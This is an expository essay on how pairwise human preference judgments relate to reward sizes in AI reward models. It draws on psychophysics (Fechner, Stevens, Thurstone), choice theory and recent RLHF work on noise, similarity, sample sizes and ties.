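Judges may not have sizes of preference in mind at all. Block and Marschak's *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* (1959) is known for a second way of modelling inconsistent choices, which Lenfant describes as making an ordinal utility random. The judge has a complete ranking on every occasion, but the ranking can change from one occasion to the next. Suppose she ranks three answers as ABC on 50 per cent of occasions, ACB on 20 per cent, BAC on 20 per cent, BCA on 5 per cent and CAB on 5 per cent. She then prefers A to B 75 per cent of the time, B to C 75 per cent and A to C 90 per cent. These are exactly the rates that the logistic curve predicted above, although she never considers how much better one answer is than another.

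*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) is mainly about the gap between choice rates and importance. The Bradley-Terry model gives equal weight to any two improvements with the same choice rate, and the paper argues that this can badly misrepresent how much they matter. For example, if 95 per cent of judges preferred an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and 95 per cent preferred the correct dose of a medicine to a dangerous one, the model would give both pairs the same score difference. In the paper's experiments, Bradley-Terry also poorly predicted the values people gave when asked directly.

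Many economists would not have expected choices alone to reveal the size of a preference. In 1935 R. G. D. Allen wrote that comparisons between increments of preference "cannot be expressed in terms of the individual's acts of choice" (quoted by Baccelli and Mongin). He thought only introspection or questioning could support them. The philosopher Patrick Suppes disagreed and spent years trying to derive such comparisons from choices. He explicitly interpreted his scales as differences in preference when the choices involved gambles or exchanges of goods, but Baccelli and Mongin find it less clear whether he also meant this for scales built from choice rates.

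### Why a perfectly consistent judge reveals only an order

Perfect choices reveal less about the size of a preference than noisy ones can. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. A person chooses between four QR codes, which have 229, 232, 242 and 248 black squares, and receives one euro for each black square in the code he picks. With unlimited time, he counts the squares and always picks the code with the most. From his choices, an observer learns the order of the codes but cannot tell whether the best one is worth one euro more than the next or a hundred.

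Now suppose he has only a few seconds, so he looks at four random squares from each code, picks the code that showed more black ones and tosses a coin if they tie. He will choose the 248-square code over the 229-square code about 54.7 per cent of the time, and over the 242-square code about 51.5 per cent of the time. These rates are 4.7 and 1.5 percentage points above one half, a ratio of about 3 to 1, which is nearly the same as the ratio between the differences of 19 and 6 squares. The sizes of the differences can be recovered from his choices because he makes more mistakes when the difference is small.

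The observer can draw this conclusion only by knowing how the mistakes arise. If the person had looked at more squares in one pair than in the other, the ratio would have been wrong. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues express this with a noise parameter λ, which shrinks as the person gets more time. Without any initial bias towards one option, the choice rate is

P(A, B) = σ((u(A) − u(B)) / λ).

An observer can learn the size of a preference from choices only when λ is in an intermediate range. If λ is very large, every choice is a coin toss and the observer learns nothing about the person's preferences. As λ approaches zero, every choice rate approaches 0 or 100 per cent and the observer learns only the order.

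A choice rate near one half is also ambiguous, because the person may find the two options equally good or may know too little to compare them. According to Lenfant, Marschak's work implies that choices alone cannot separate these causes. For example, if 52 per cent of judges prefer one medical answer to another, the answers may be equally good, or the judges may not have checked the facts. Other evidence, such as how long the judges took, might help to tell which.

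A finite number of choices may not settle even the order of someone's preferences. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) gives the example of a person who always prefers the larger of two numbers but is offered only numbers strictly between 0 and 1. After any finite number of choices, some continuous preference fits them all but ranks 0 above 1. The problem disappears if the experimenter can assume that one direction is objectively better, such as more money over less. Chatbot answers have no such agreed direction, so a reward model has to depend on built-in assumptions about which answers are alike. *Recovering Utility* (2023), by the same economists, shows that the sizes of preferences are even harder to recover. Estimates that fit ever larger sets of choices can converge on the wrong utility function, even when the theory allows only one correct answer.

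### What comparisons determine about a reward

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what unlimited comparisons determine about a reward. In its setting, an agent collects a reward at each of many steps. A judge compares two stretches of the agent's behaviour and tends to prefer the one with the higher total reward.

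If the judge's noise is logistic and its strength is known, comparisons of stretches of any length determine the reward of every possible step exactly. This result depends on allowing a wide range of comparisons, including a single step against an empty stretch, whose total of zero supplies the zero point. If the judge compares only complete runs, adding the same constant to every run's total leaves every choice rate unchanged.

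A judge without noise reveals less than a noisy one. At best, her choices determine everything about the rewards except their unit. In some environments they show only the order of the rewards and which are zero, so some differences could be larger and others smaller without contradicting any choice. Skalse and colleagues stress that the advantage of noisy judges relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on infinite data. Many other kinds of noise would not reveal the sizes of preferences.

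A chatbot's reward model is trained on a narrower set of comparisons. Because judges normally compare answers to the same prompt, every prompt has its own free constant, like the separate zero points in the Gaussian models above. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes a similar point about whole subjects. If judges compare poems only with poems and programs only with programs, the data provide no basis for saying that a poem deserves a higher reward than a program, even though a network trained on both will produce numbers that look comparable.

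These constants do little harm in the last step of training, where the algorithm compares answers to the same prompt and the constant cancels out. Differences in noise remain, however. Suppose an arithmetic answer and a poetry answer are each better than their rivals by the same amount, but judges are half as noisy about arithmetic. If the reward gap is 0.405 for the poetry pair, it is 0.81 for the arithmetic pair. Training would then favour the better arithmetic answer far more strongly than the better poetry answer, as the earlier calculation with these two gaps showed. The same thing happens if careful judges handle one topic and hurried judges another.

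### When an order is enough

Developers may not need to know the size of a preference. If a program generates ten answers and shows the user the one with the highest reward, any reward model that ranks the answers correctly will pick the same one. More generally, Skalse and colleagues treat missing information as harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same decision. They note that most kinds of data they studied are good enough for finding the best possible behaviour in a fixed environment, but noiseless comparisons can fail when chance affects the outcome.

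Suppose a chatbot can either give a cautious answer or make a guess that is equally likely to be excellent or wrong. Everyone ranks the excellent answer first, the cautious answer second and the wrong answer last. If those answers score 10, 9 and 0, the cautious answer is better than the guess, which averages 5. If they score 10, 1 and 0, the guess is better. The ranking is the same in both cases, so it can't determine whether the chatbot should guess.

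Choices between gambles can also reveal the sizes of preferences, even without noise. If a judge prefers an even chance of W or Z to an even chance of X or Y, and she maximises her average score, then u(W) + u(Z) > u(X) + u(Y), and therefore u(W) − u(X) > u(Y) − u(Z). Skalse and colleagues show that enough choices of this kind determine the total rewards up to a zero point and a unit. The assumption that she maximises an average replaces the assumption about noise. Davidson, Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel tried the method in the 1950s. They found that people had favourites between heads and tails and between odd and even numbers, so they used a die engraved with the nonsense syllables ZEJ and ZOJ. Baccelli and Mongin report that the data were inconclusive about whether people choose by average score.

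The usual last step of training also needs the sizes of preferences, as the arithmetic example showed. Trade-offs between prompts need them too, and *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* gives this as a central reason to collect information about size. Suppose a new version of a chatbot is slightly friendlier on 95 prompts out of 100 and gives worse medical advice on the other 5. It wins 95 to 5 if we count only the direction of each preference. Whether it is the better chatbot depends on how much the added friendliness matters compared with the worse medical advice.

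Averaging over people raises the same problem, as well as the question of how to compare one person's scale with another's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooled comparisons do not yield a neutral human preference, because the result depends on who judged which pairs and on the loss function. Pairwise choices may not even show how opinions are distributed. Suppose half the people in one group rank three answers ABC and the other half rank them CBA, while in another group all six possible rankings are equally common. In both groups, each answer in a pair is chosen 50 per cent of the time, although the first group is deeply divided and agrees that B is in the middle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise choices cannot identify such a distribution and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. Complete rankings would distinguish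 these two groups, but they would not show whether the people who put A first care more than those who put C first.

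## Is a difference that is noticed more often a larger difference?

The calculations so far assume that a difference people notice more often is a larger difference. This is hard to check for AI answers, because the votes are usually the only measure of the difference. With tones and weights, experimenters can also ask people how large a difference feels, and the answers often don't match how frequently people notice it.

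### Equal steps or growing steps?

Fechner held that magnitudes a person judges equal can be added together. If every just noticeable difference counts as one equal step, and Weber's fraction for weights is a thirtieth, then about 21 steps lie between 15 and 30 grams and another 21 between 30 and 60, so the two increases should feel the same size. Counting steps this way gives Fechner's logarithmic formula, S = k log I, where S is the sensation and I is the intensity relative to the threshold.

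S. S. Stevens, a psychologist at Harvard, asked people for the size of the sensation itself. In his method of magnitude estimation, the experimenter plays a tone, calls its loudness 10, and plays other tones. The listener gives each one a number in proportion, such as 20 for a tone that sounds twice as loud. The numbers followed a power law,

S = cI^b,

where c depends on the unit and the exponent b on the kind of sensation. Stevens (1958), in *Problems and Methods of Psychophysics*, counted at least 16 kinds that obey it. The exponents ran from about 0.3 for loudness and brightness to 3.5 for electric current applied to the fingers. Doubling the intensity multiplies the loudness of a tone by 1.23 and the strength of a shock by more than 11. Under Fechner's formula, doubling always adds the same amount.

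The two formulas give different sizes for a just noticeable difference. If Weber's law and the power law both hold, each noticeable step adds a constant percentage to the sensation, so the steps grow as the tones get louder. Stevens measured loudness in sones and gave the example of two pairs of tones, one at 1.0 and 1.5 sones and the other at 100 and 101. People confuse the tones in the second pair more often, although the difference between them is twice as large. Suppose, for illustration, that the impressions of each tone's loudness have a dispersion equal to 10 per cent of their average. Thurstone's law then predicts that listeners pick the louder tone 99.7 per cent of the time in the first pair and 53 per cent in the second.

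Stevens (1957), in *On the psychophysical law*, limited this objection to sensations of "how much", such as loudness, brightness and heaviness. For sensations of "what kind" or "where", such as pitch and position, he thought noticeable steps were roughly equal in felt size. He saw the same division when people sorted stimuli into categories meant to be evenly spaced. Loudness categories were narrow at the quiet end, where listeners discriminate well, and wide at the loud end. Pitch categories could be even.

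Stevens noted that when the dispersion grows in proportion to the sensation, the usual treatment of paired comparisons produces equal ratios instead of equal intervals. Three items equally spaced on a Case V scale could then have felt values of 1, 2 and 4, just as equal differences between Bradley-Terry scores correspond to equal ratios between strengths. Stevens's solution was to also collect numerical judgments of the sensations, which helps only if people's numbers can be trusted.

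### Do the estimates measure sensation or the use of numbers?

If a listener reported the square of the loudness she felt, her reports would still follow a power law, but with twice the correct exponent, and no one could detect the error from her reports alone.

Marks (1974), in *On scales of sensation*, collected several decades of loudness experiments and found a discrepancy of just this size. The median exponent was 0.54 when people judged ratios or magnitudes, and 0.27 when they judged intervals, for example by setting a tone halfway between two others. (These exponents are for sound pressure. Energy is proportional to the square of pressure, so an exponent of 0.54 for pressure corresponds to 0.27 for energy, close to Stevens's 0.3.) The exponents also varied within each kind of experiment. They tended to be larger when the experimenter used a narrow range of tones, and when listeners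 adjusted tones to match given numbers rather than assigning numbers to given tones. The exponents of individual listeners in the same experiment could differ by a factor of two.

Stevens had a method that didn't require observers to give numbers. The experimenter shows two lights, and the observer adjusts two sounds until the ratio of their loudnesses seems to match the ratio of the brightnesses. In early trials, observers set the sounds to about the same physical ratio as the lights, as expected if both sensations follow power laws with an exponent near 0.3. Stevens acknowledged that such matching can show only how two exponents compare, so 0.15 for both would have fitted equally well.

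The result does not rule out Fechner's logarithms either. Suppose that observers really match differences, and that loudness and brightness are both logarithmic. Then

k₁ log(I₁ / I₂) = k₂ log(J₁ / J₂), so I₁ / I₂ = (J₁ / J₂)^(k₂/k₁),

where I stands for the sounds and J for the lights. This is the same power relation that Stevens expected from matching ratios. His own review mentions an experiment by Garner in which listeners seemed unable to keep the two tasks, equalising ratios and equalising intervals, apart.

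A more direct test is whether the numbers people use for loudness multiply as they do in arithmetic. Ellermeier and Faulhammer (2000) asked listeners to produce loudness ratios, for example by making one tone twice or three times as loud as another. Doubling and then tripling the loudness led to about the same tone as tripling and then doubling it, which supports the idea that listeners have a consistent sense of ratio. But the result often differed from the tone the same listeners chose as six times as loud. Listeners therefore seem to use "three times as loud" consistently but not to mean a literal ratio of three, which casts doubt on exponents that depend on taking the numbers literally.

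Marks proposed that people have two scales, one for the magnitude of a sensation and one for how unlike two sensations are, rather than concluding that one kind of judgment was wrong. In his example, a listener rates the loudness of three sounds as 1, 2 and 3 but denies that the two steps between them are equal, because the second sound is more like the third than like the first. If Marks is right, "how much better" is ambiguous even for one careful judge. She could rate two answers 6 and 8 for quality and still have no view on whether the gap between them equals the gap between answers rated 2 and 4.

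### Asking which of two differences is larger

Difference scaling gets at felt differences without asking for any numbers. The observer sees or hears two pairs, A with B and C with D, and says which pair differs more. In the modern version, maximum likelihood difference scaling, the chance of choosing the second pair is

P(C and D differ more) = Φ((|S_C − S_D| − |S_A − S_B|) / σ),

where σ is the noise in comparing the two differences. A computer then searches for the scores that make the observer's answers most probable. Both differences can be so large that nobody would ever mistake A for B. The spacing of the scores therefore does not depend on how often people confuse neighbouring items, and one can compare it with a scale built from such confusions. The method does assume that σ is the same for every pair of differences.

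Loudness data support Fechner's idea fairly well but fit his formula poorly. In *Loudness and loudness discrimination*, Parker and Schneider (1980) took thresholds from seven published studies, each threshold being the difference at which listeners could tell two tones apart about 71 to 76 per cent of the time. They assumed that loudness is a power function of sound energy and looked for the exponent that would make every threshold the same loudness difference. Across nine sets of data, the best exponents ranged from 0.07 to 0.15 and averaged 0.11, which is equivalent to 0.22 for sound pressure. For Parker and Schneider's 1974 experiments, in which listeners judged differences and similarities between clearly different tones, Marks lists sound-pressure exponents of 0.27 and 0.24. These are close to the 0.22 from thresholds, and all three are at most half of the 0.54 from magnitude judgments.

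For example, the table compares raising a tone from 60 to 80 decibels with raising it from 40 to 60. Each 20-decibel step multiplies the tone's sound pressure by ten.

| Basis of the scale | Exponent (sound pressure) | Size of the upper step relative to the lower |
|---|---|---|
| Fechner's formula | none (logarithm) | 1.0 |
| Thresholds | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| Judged similarities and differences | 0.24 to 0.27 | 1.7 to 1.9 |
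| Magnitude judgments | 0.54 | 3.5 |

Fechner's formula fails here because Weber's law isn't quite true for loudness. To notice a difference, listeners need a slightly smaller percentage increase in intensity at high intensities than at low ones, and this is enough to turn the logarithm into a power law. Stevens proposed instead that every noticeable step adds a constant percentage of loudness. His proposal implies Weber's law exactly, so it fitted the nine sets of data worse than the assumption that every step adds the same amount of loudness.

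The agreement is less secure than it appears in the table. Parker and Schneider chose each exponent to make the thresholds as equal as possible, so the equality is partly a result of their method, and one of the nine data sets had only two usable points, which a curve of this kind can fit perfectly. A third model fitted about as well. It adds a fixed amount to every loudness and assumes that a constant ratio between the resulting values is noticeable. They preferred the simpler model because this fixed amount would have had to vary between 19 and 13 million across studies. Some judgments of difference also disagree with the thresholds. In one experiment in Marks's table, numerical estimates of loudness intervals gave an exponent of 0.58, more than twice the value from thresholds and about the same as the value for magnitudes.

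### When the noise grows with the sensation

Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli (2024), in *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli*, explain why thresholds alone could not have settled the dispute. They describe sensitivity to a small change in a stimulus s as

D(s) = |μ′(s)| / σ(s),

where μ(s) is the average internal response, μ′(s) is how fast it changes, and σ(s) is its standard deviation. This is the differential form of Thurstone's ratio of difference to noise. Under Weber's law, D(s) is proportional to 1/s. Fechner's explanation is a logarithmic response with constant noise. But take any power law, μ(s) = s^b. Its slope is proportional to s^(b−1), so Weber's law requires

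σ(s) ∝ s^(b−1) × s = s^b.

Weber's law holds for every exponent, whether 0.3 or 3.5, as long as the noise grows in proportion to the average response. More generally, any rising curve for the average can reproduce any pattern of sensitivity if one chooses the noise to match.

Zhou and colleagues treat intensity ratings as a measurement of the average response, which supplies the missing information. They also worked in the other direction, using measured sensitivity and a noise model based on the firing of nerve cells to predict people's ratings for five sensory attributes, and report accurate predictions. The fit had some freedom, since three parameters still had to be set for each attribute. It also assumes that ratings reflect the average response, up to a change of scale, an assumption that critics of Stevens reject. But it shows that Fechner's and Stevens's data do not have to contradict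 each other. Discriminability and felt size can come from the same internal response and still give different scales, because only discriminability depends on the noise.

Thurstone made a similar distinction in *Three Psychophysical Laws*, three decades before Stevens's papers. He points out that Weber's law concerns how often people confuse two stimuli, while Fechner's concerns how sensation grows with the stimulus. If observers never made errors, Fechner's law could still be true, but Weber's law could not exist.

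### Three scales for the same handwriting

Handwriting quality, like the quality of an AI answer, can't be measured in physical units, so experiments on handwriting are closer to the problem of reward models than experiments on loudness. Kate Hevner, who worked under Thurstone's supervision, had the same people judge the same handwriting specimens by three methods. To produce the specimens, 320 people, from schoolchildren to handwriting experts, wrote the phrase "A very good explanation". Ten adults sorted the results by quality, and Hevner used their ratings to select 72 specimens that ran evenly from best to worst.

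Hevner asked judges to consider only neatness and uniformity, and 370 people completed all three tasks, each working alone for about an hour. For equal-appearing intervals, they sorted the 72 specimens into eleven piles, from best to worst. For order of merit, they ranked 20 of the specimens. For paired comparison, they chose the better specimen in each of the 190 possible pairs of these 20. Hevner applied Case V to the paired comparisons and also to the rankings, after converting each ranking into the pairwise preferences it implies. For the piles, she used each specimen's median position as its value.

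The rankings and paired comparisons gave practically the same scale. Plotted against each other, the 20 values fell on a straight line with a slope of 1.18, so only the unit differed. The Case V scores also reproduced the observed choice rates well, with an average error of 2.4 percentage points for the paired comparisons and 1.2 for the rankings. The piles gave a different scale, and plotting it against either of the others produced a curve, so two differences that were equal by choice rate were not always equal in piles.

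Hevner, in *An Empirical Study of Three Psychophysical Methods*, favored scales based on choice rates over those based on sorting specimens into piles. Her best argument is that sorting has an "end effect". A judge can put an average specimen too high or too low, but because there are no piles beyond the top and bottom ones, the judge can only put the best specimens too low and the worst too high. This skews the results at both ends. Her other arguments are weaker. She cited the agreement between rankings and paired comparisons, but this is little evidence about felt size, because both scales apply the same formula to how often the same people preferred one specimen to another. She also objected that the pile values do not use the discriminal error as a unit, which assumes that discriminability is the right measure. Stevens rejected both kinds of scale for sensations of "how much", and no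 one knows whether the excellence of handwriting is that kind of sensation, like loudness, or another kind, like pitch.

Case V can be internally consistent, fitting choice rates closely, and still get the distances wrong, as in Thurstone's example of three specimens with unequal dispersions. He later found signs of unequal dispersions in real data. In *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, 250 high-school pupils chose which of two nationalities or ethnic groups they would rather associate with, for all 78 pairs of 13 groups. When all groups were assumed to have equal dispersions, the average error in the predicted choice rates was 3.6 percentage points. Allowing each group its own dispersion reduced it to 2.5. A model with twelve more free parameters should fit somewhat better anyway, and Thurstone warned that the individual estimates probably had large errors. Still,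 the group with the largest estimated dispersion was the one for which Case V had predicted worst.

### Why similar items are easier to compare

Noise can also depend on the pair. Thurstone's full law includes the correlation r between a judge's impressions of two items, which Cases III and V set to zero. If both items have a dispersion of 1, the standard deviation of the difference is √(2 − 2r), and

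P(A preferred to B) = Φ((S_A − S_B) / √(2 − 2r)).

The score difference is 0.3 in every row of the table, and only the correlation changes. The last column gives the distance someone using Case V would infer from the choice rate.

| Correlation | Noise in the comparison | Choice rate | Distance according to Case V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 58% | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 62% | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 75% | 0.95 |
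| 0.99 | 0.14 | 98% | 3.00 |

A judge's impressions of two drafts of one essay could have a correlation close to 0.99. Suppose the second draft corrects a wrong date and is otherwise identical. If the judge is tired or has little patience for the essay's jokes, she thinks less of both drafts. These reactions cancel when she compares them, leaving only the difference in the date. At that correlation, if the correction is worth 0.3, she prefers the corrected draft 98 per cent of the time.

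Suppose that she now compares two different essays on the same question, one funny and one thorough, whose scores also differ by 0.3. Her patience for jokes affects only her impression of the funny one. If her impressions of the two essays are independent, she prefers the better essay 58 per cent of the time. For her to prefer it 98 per cent of the time, its score would have to be higher by 3, ten times the value of the corrected date. A score difference of 1 would give only 76 per cent, so she can notice a small difference more often than a much larger one.

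A Bradley-Terry reward model that fitted both choice rates exactly would have a reward gap of 4.06 between the drafts and 0.34 between the unlike essays. It would overstate the importance of the date by a factor of 12 relative to the difference between the essays.

These figures assume that the judge notices the error. If half of the judges overlook the date, the drafts look identical to them and they choose at random, so the choice rate falls to about 74 per cent. The drop reflects inattention, and the correction may matter just as much to anyone who relies on the date.

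Comparing three items in pairs can expose the problem. Call the corrected draft A and the uncorrected one B, and add a different essay, C, whose score is 0.1 above A's. C beats A 53 per cent of the time, and A beats B 98 per cent of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require C to beat B at least 98 per cent of the time. The true rate is 61 per cent, because C is so different from both drafts that its small advantage is hard to see. No set of scores can reproduce these three rates with any single link function.

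The psychologists Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo argued in 1969 that similarity makes options easier to compare in this way. The economists Junnan He and Paulo Natenzon have since studied a general model, called moderate utility, in which

P(A preferred to B) = F((u(A) − u(B)) / d(A, B)),

where F is a rising curve and d(A, B) is the distance between the options, a measure of how unlike they are. Thurstone's √(2 − 2r) is one such distance. A distance must obey the triangle inequality, so going from C to B directly cannot be longer than going through A. This gives

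(u(C) − u(B)) / d(C, B) ≥ ((u(C) − u(A)) + (u(A) − u(B))) / (d(C, A) + d(A, B)),

if C is the best of the three and B the worst. The right-hand side always lies between the separate ratios for C against A and for A against B. C must therefore beat B at least as often as the smaller of the two other rates. In the example this means at least 53 per cent, which the true rate of 61 per cent satisfies.

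The model can fit choice rates that Bradley-Terry cannot, but it makes distances between scores harder to recover. Because each pair has its own noise level, a choice rate of 98 per cent could reflect a large advantage between unlike answers or a small one between similar answers. Distinguishing the two requires a separate measure of similarity. For text, a program could count the words that two drafts share, but a judge's sense of their similarity may not match that count. For example, changing "safe" to "unsafe" in an answer about medicine alters only one word but may change everything the judge cares about.

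## How many judgments does a small difference need before it stands out from noise?

The 100 judges split 60 to 40 in favour of answer A. If the two answers were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance in 5.7 per cent of such polls. The result therefore narrowly misses the usual 5 per cent standard for concluding that A is better, and it is even weaker evidence of how much better A is.

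How many judgments a developer needs depends on what she wants to know. She may want to know only which answer is better, or she may want to estimate the score difference. She can estimate it to within a fixed amount, in units of the judges' noise, or to within a percentage of its own size, for example to say that one difference is twice another. Near-ties need the most judgments to tell which answer is better or to estimate the difference to within a percentage, but the fewest to estimate it to within a fixed amount. The calculations below assume that the judges vote independently and that the logistic curve describes them, so they account only for random variation in the votes.

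### Which answer is better?

Suppose the developer knows that one of two answers wins 60 per cent of the time but not which one. A single vote for A makes it 60 per cent likely that A is the better answer. Information theory measures this gain in bits, where one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. If the better answer wins at a rate p, one judgment carries

1 − H(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

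bits about the direction. H(p) is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the vote itself is. At 60 per cent the vote is almost as unpredictable as a coin toss, so it carries only 0.029 bits.

The last column of the table gives the number of judgments a standard statistical test needs to detect the real difference 80 per cent of the time, with a false positive rate of 5 per cent for exact ties.

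| Choice rate | Score difference | Bits per judgment | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | 0.001 | 4,900 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.007 | 780 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.029 | 190 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.19 | 29 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.53 | 10 |

A small score difference d needs about 31/d² judgments to stand out from noise, so halving d quadruples the number needed. In every row, the judgments add up to between 5 and 6 bits. That is more than the one bit contained in the direction itself, because later judgments mostly repeat what earlier ones have shown.

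With 100,000 judgments, a developer could establish which option people prefer in only about 530 pairs as close as the example pair. This is why reward models pool single votes from many similar pairs.

### How large is the difference in units of noise?

When A wins, the log-likelihood of the vote is ln p, and when B wins it is ln(1 − p). Its slope, as the assumed score difference changes, is 1 − p after a win and −p after a loss. These are the same forces that pushed the reward gap up and down in the training example. Their average square is

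p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Statisticians call this quantity the Fisher information of one judgment. It adds up over judgments, and N of them give the estimated difference a standard error of

1 / √(N p(1 − p)).

For the example pair, the standard error is 1/√24, or 0.20, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from almost zero to 0.81. With τ at 0.1, as in the earlier training example, a chatbot trained on the lower value would write the two answers about equally often, while one trained on the upper value would almost always write A.

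The information p(1 − p) is largest at a choice rate of one half. Votes are noisiest there, but the logistic curve is also steepest, and the steepness matters more. Raising the score difference from 0 to 1 moves the choice rate from 50 to 73 per cent, while raising it from 4 to 5 moves the rate only from 98.2 to 99.3 per cent. With the error rates of the test above, distinguishing a difference of 0 from one of 1 takes 34 judgments, and distinguishing 4 from 5 takes about 850.

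Thurstone made the same point in 1927. His method combines an equation from each pair, and he warned against giving them all equal weight, since choice rates of 55 and 99 per cent are not equally reliable. A small error in the choice rate becomes an error in distance when divided by Z, the height of the normal curve at that point. The standard error of the distance is therefore proportional to √(p(1 − p)/N)/Z. He weighted each equation by the inverse square of this, which for equal numbers of judgments is

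Z² / (p(1 − p)).

The weight is 0.63 at a choice rate of 55 per cent and 0.07 at 99 per cent, so the near-tie counts almost nine times as much. On the logistic scale, which stretches extreme rates more, the ratio is 25. Thurstone left the dispersions of the two items out of the weight to keep the arithmetic simple, so his method gives a pair of ambiguous specimens the same weight as a pair of clear ones with the same choice rate.

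### How large is the error compared with the difference?

An error of 0.2 is small for a difference of 2 and hopeless for a difference of 0.2. Dividing the standard error by the difference gives the relative error,

1 / (d √(N p(1 − p))).

The table shows it for 100 judgments.

| Choice rate | Score difference | Standard error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 100% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.20 | 50% |
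| 75% | 1.10 | 0.23 | 21% |
| 92% | 2.44 | 0.37 | 15% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.01 | 22% |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 3.16 | 46% |

The relative error is smallest where d²p(1 − p) is largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives d(2p − 1) = 2, which holds at a difference of about 2.4 and a choice rate of about 92 per cent. The relative error is larger for closer pairs because the difference itself is small, and for more one-sided pairs because the loser gets few votes. For the example pair, reducing the relative error to 20 per cent would take about 630 judgments, more than three times the number needed to establish the direction.

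The bottom row is too optimistic. At a true choice rate of 99.9 per cent, a poll of 100 judges is unanimous nine times out of ten, and the logistic formula then gives an infinite score difference. From a unanimous poll, the developer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the choice rate is at least 97 per cent and that the score difference is at least 3.5, with no upper limit.

Under these formulas, near-ties can be the least informative pairs about the direction of a difference and the most informative about its size. After a vote of 55 to 45, the confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 0.6, which includes zero, so the direction remains uncertain. After a vote of 99 to 1, the interval runs from 2.6 to 6.6. This settles the direction, but the interval is five times as wide, and its upper end is two and a half times its lower end.

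### When judges may declare a tie

Some pairs of answers are so close that choosing between them seems pointless. In one widely used dataset, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine, and the two answers are "What kind of running are you interested in?" and "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) cites an average reward gap of 0.0027 between them across ten reward models. If the true score difference were that small, it would take more than four million judgments to establish which answer scores higher.

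Thurstone's model has no ties, although he admitted that real judges probably don't respond to every tiny difference. In 1956 the psychologist Duncan Luce described preferences with a threshold, which he called semiorders. Each item has a score, and a person is indifferent between two items whose scores differ by less than a fixed amount. Someone might be unable to choose between 7 and 8 grams of sugar, or between 8 and 9, and still prefer 9 to 7. So a chain of ties doesn't show that the first and last items are equal.

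In a pure semiorder, choices are perfectly consistent above the threshold, which real choices are not. The statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper combined the threshold with noise in 1967. In their model, the judge's impression of the difference fluctuates, and she declares a tie whenever it is within α of zero. This gives

P(A wins) = σ(d − α), P(B wins) = σ(−d − α),

with ties making up the rest. Roger Davidson, a statistician and not the philosopher Donald Davidson, proposed a different model in 1970. He wanted the ratio of A's wins to B's wins to equal the ratio of their strengths, as in the Bradley-Terry model, however many judges call a tie. If the strengths are a and b, his model gives

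P(A wins) = a / (a + b + 2ν√(ab)), P(tie) = 2ν√(ab) / (a + b + 2ν√(ab)),

where ν controls how common ties are.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, set both models so that equal answers tie half the time. This requires ν = 1 and α = ln 3, or about 1.10, which is equal to the just noticeable difference at 75 per cent. For the example pair, with a score difference of 0.405, the models predict the shares below. The last two rows show the Bradley-Terry estimates from these shares if the developer discarded the ties or split them equally between the answers.

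| | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 33.3% | 30.3% |
| B wins | 18.2% | 20.2% |
| Tie | 48.5% | 49.5% |
| Inferred difference, ties discarded | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Inferred difference, ties divided | 0.31 | 0.20 |

Discarding ties does no harm if Davidson's model is correct, but it exaggerates the difference by 50% if the Rao-Kupper model is correct. We can't tell which model is correct from votes on a single pair, because both can fit any shares of wins, losses and ties by adjusting the difference and the tie parameter.

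Dividing the ties equally has the same effect as forcing judges to choose when they would rather call a tie, if they then choose at random. Liu, Ge and Zhu make this assumption and prove that, in the Rao-Kupper model, the usual loss would lead to a reward gap of

d + ln[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^−d) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^−d)],

where θ is e^α. The added term always pulls the gap towards zero. At θ = 3, small differences shrink by a quarter, while a difference of 5 shrinks only to 4.5, because the loss can never exceed 0.51. Forced choices would therefore make large differences look larger relative to small ones. In Davidson's model with ν = 1, random choices halve every difference, which changes only the unit.

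People do not choose entirely at random, however. Peirce and Jastrow were right more often than chance even when they had no confidence, and a tie option would have lost those answers. In the Rao-Kupper model, a forced choice between two equal answers carries Fisher information of 0.25 if the judge follows her faint impression and 0.14 if she tosses a coin. A judgment with a tie option still carries more, 0.28, because the remaining votes come from judges with clearer impressions. Asking the judges who call a tie which way they lean would raise it to 0.31. The tie option helps even more for one-sided pairs. At a difference of 2.2, where a forced choice would go to the better answer 90 per cent of the time, it raises the information from 0.09 to 0.19.

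These gains depend on knowing the threshold, which varies from judge to judge. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in *Webis-ArgQuality-20*, a dataset of comparisons between arguments, people called a tie in 14 per cent of comparisons of logic and 18 per cent of those of rhetoric. One small language model given the task called a tie up to 92 per cent of the time, so its ties are poor evidence that two arguments are equally good.

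Draws can also mislead when the aim is to compare chatbots rather than answers. On "arena" websites, users compare answers from two chatbots, and their votes update the chatbots' ratings. A draw normally moves the two ratings closer together. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) reports that draws make up 30 to 40 per cent of votes in three such datasets, and that ignoring them when updating the ratings made predictions of later votes 1 to 3 per cent more accurate. Draws were about 1.4 times as common for very easy questions and for highly objective ones. Chatbots that differ in ability can still give equally good answers to such questions, for example when both add two numbers correctly.

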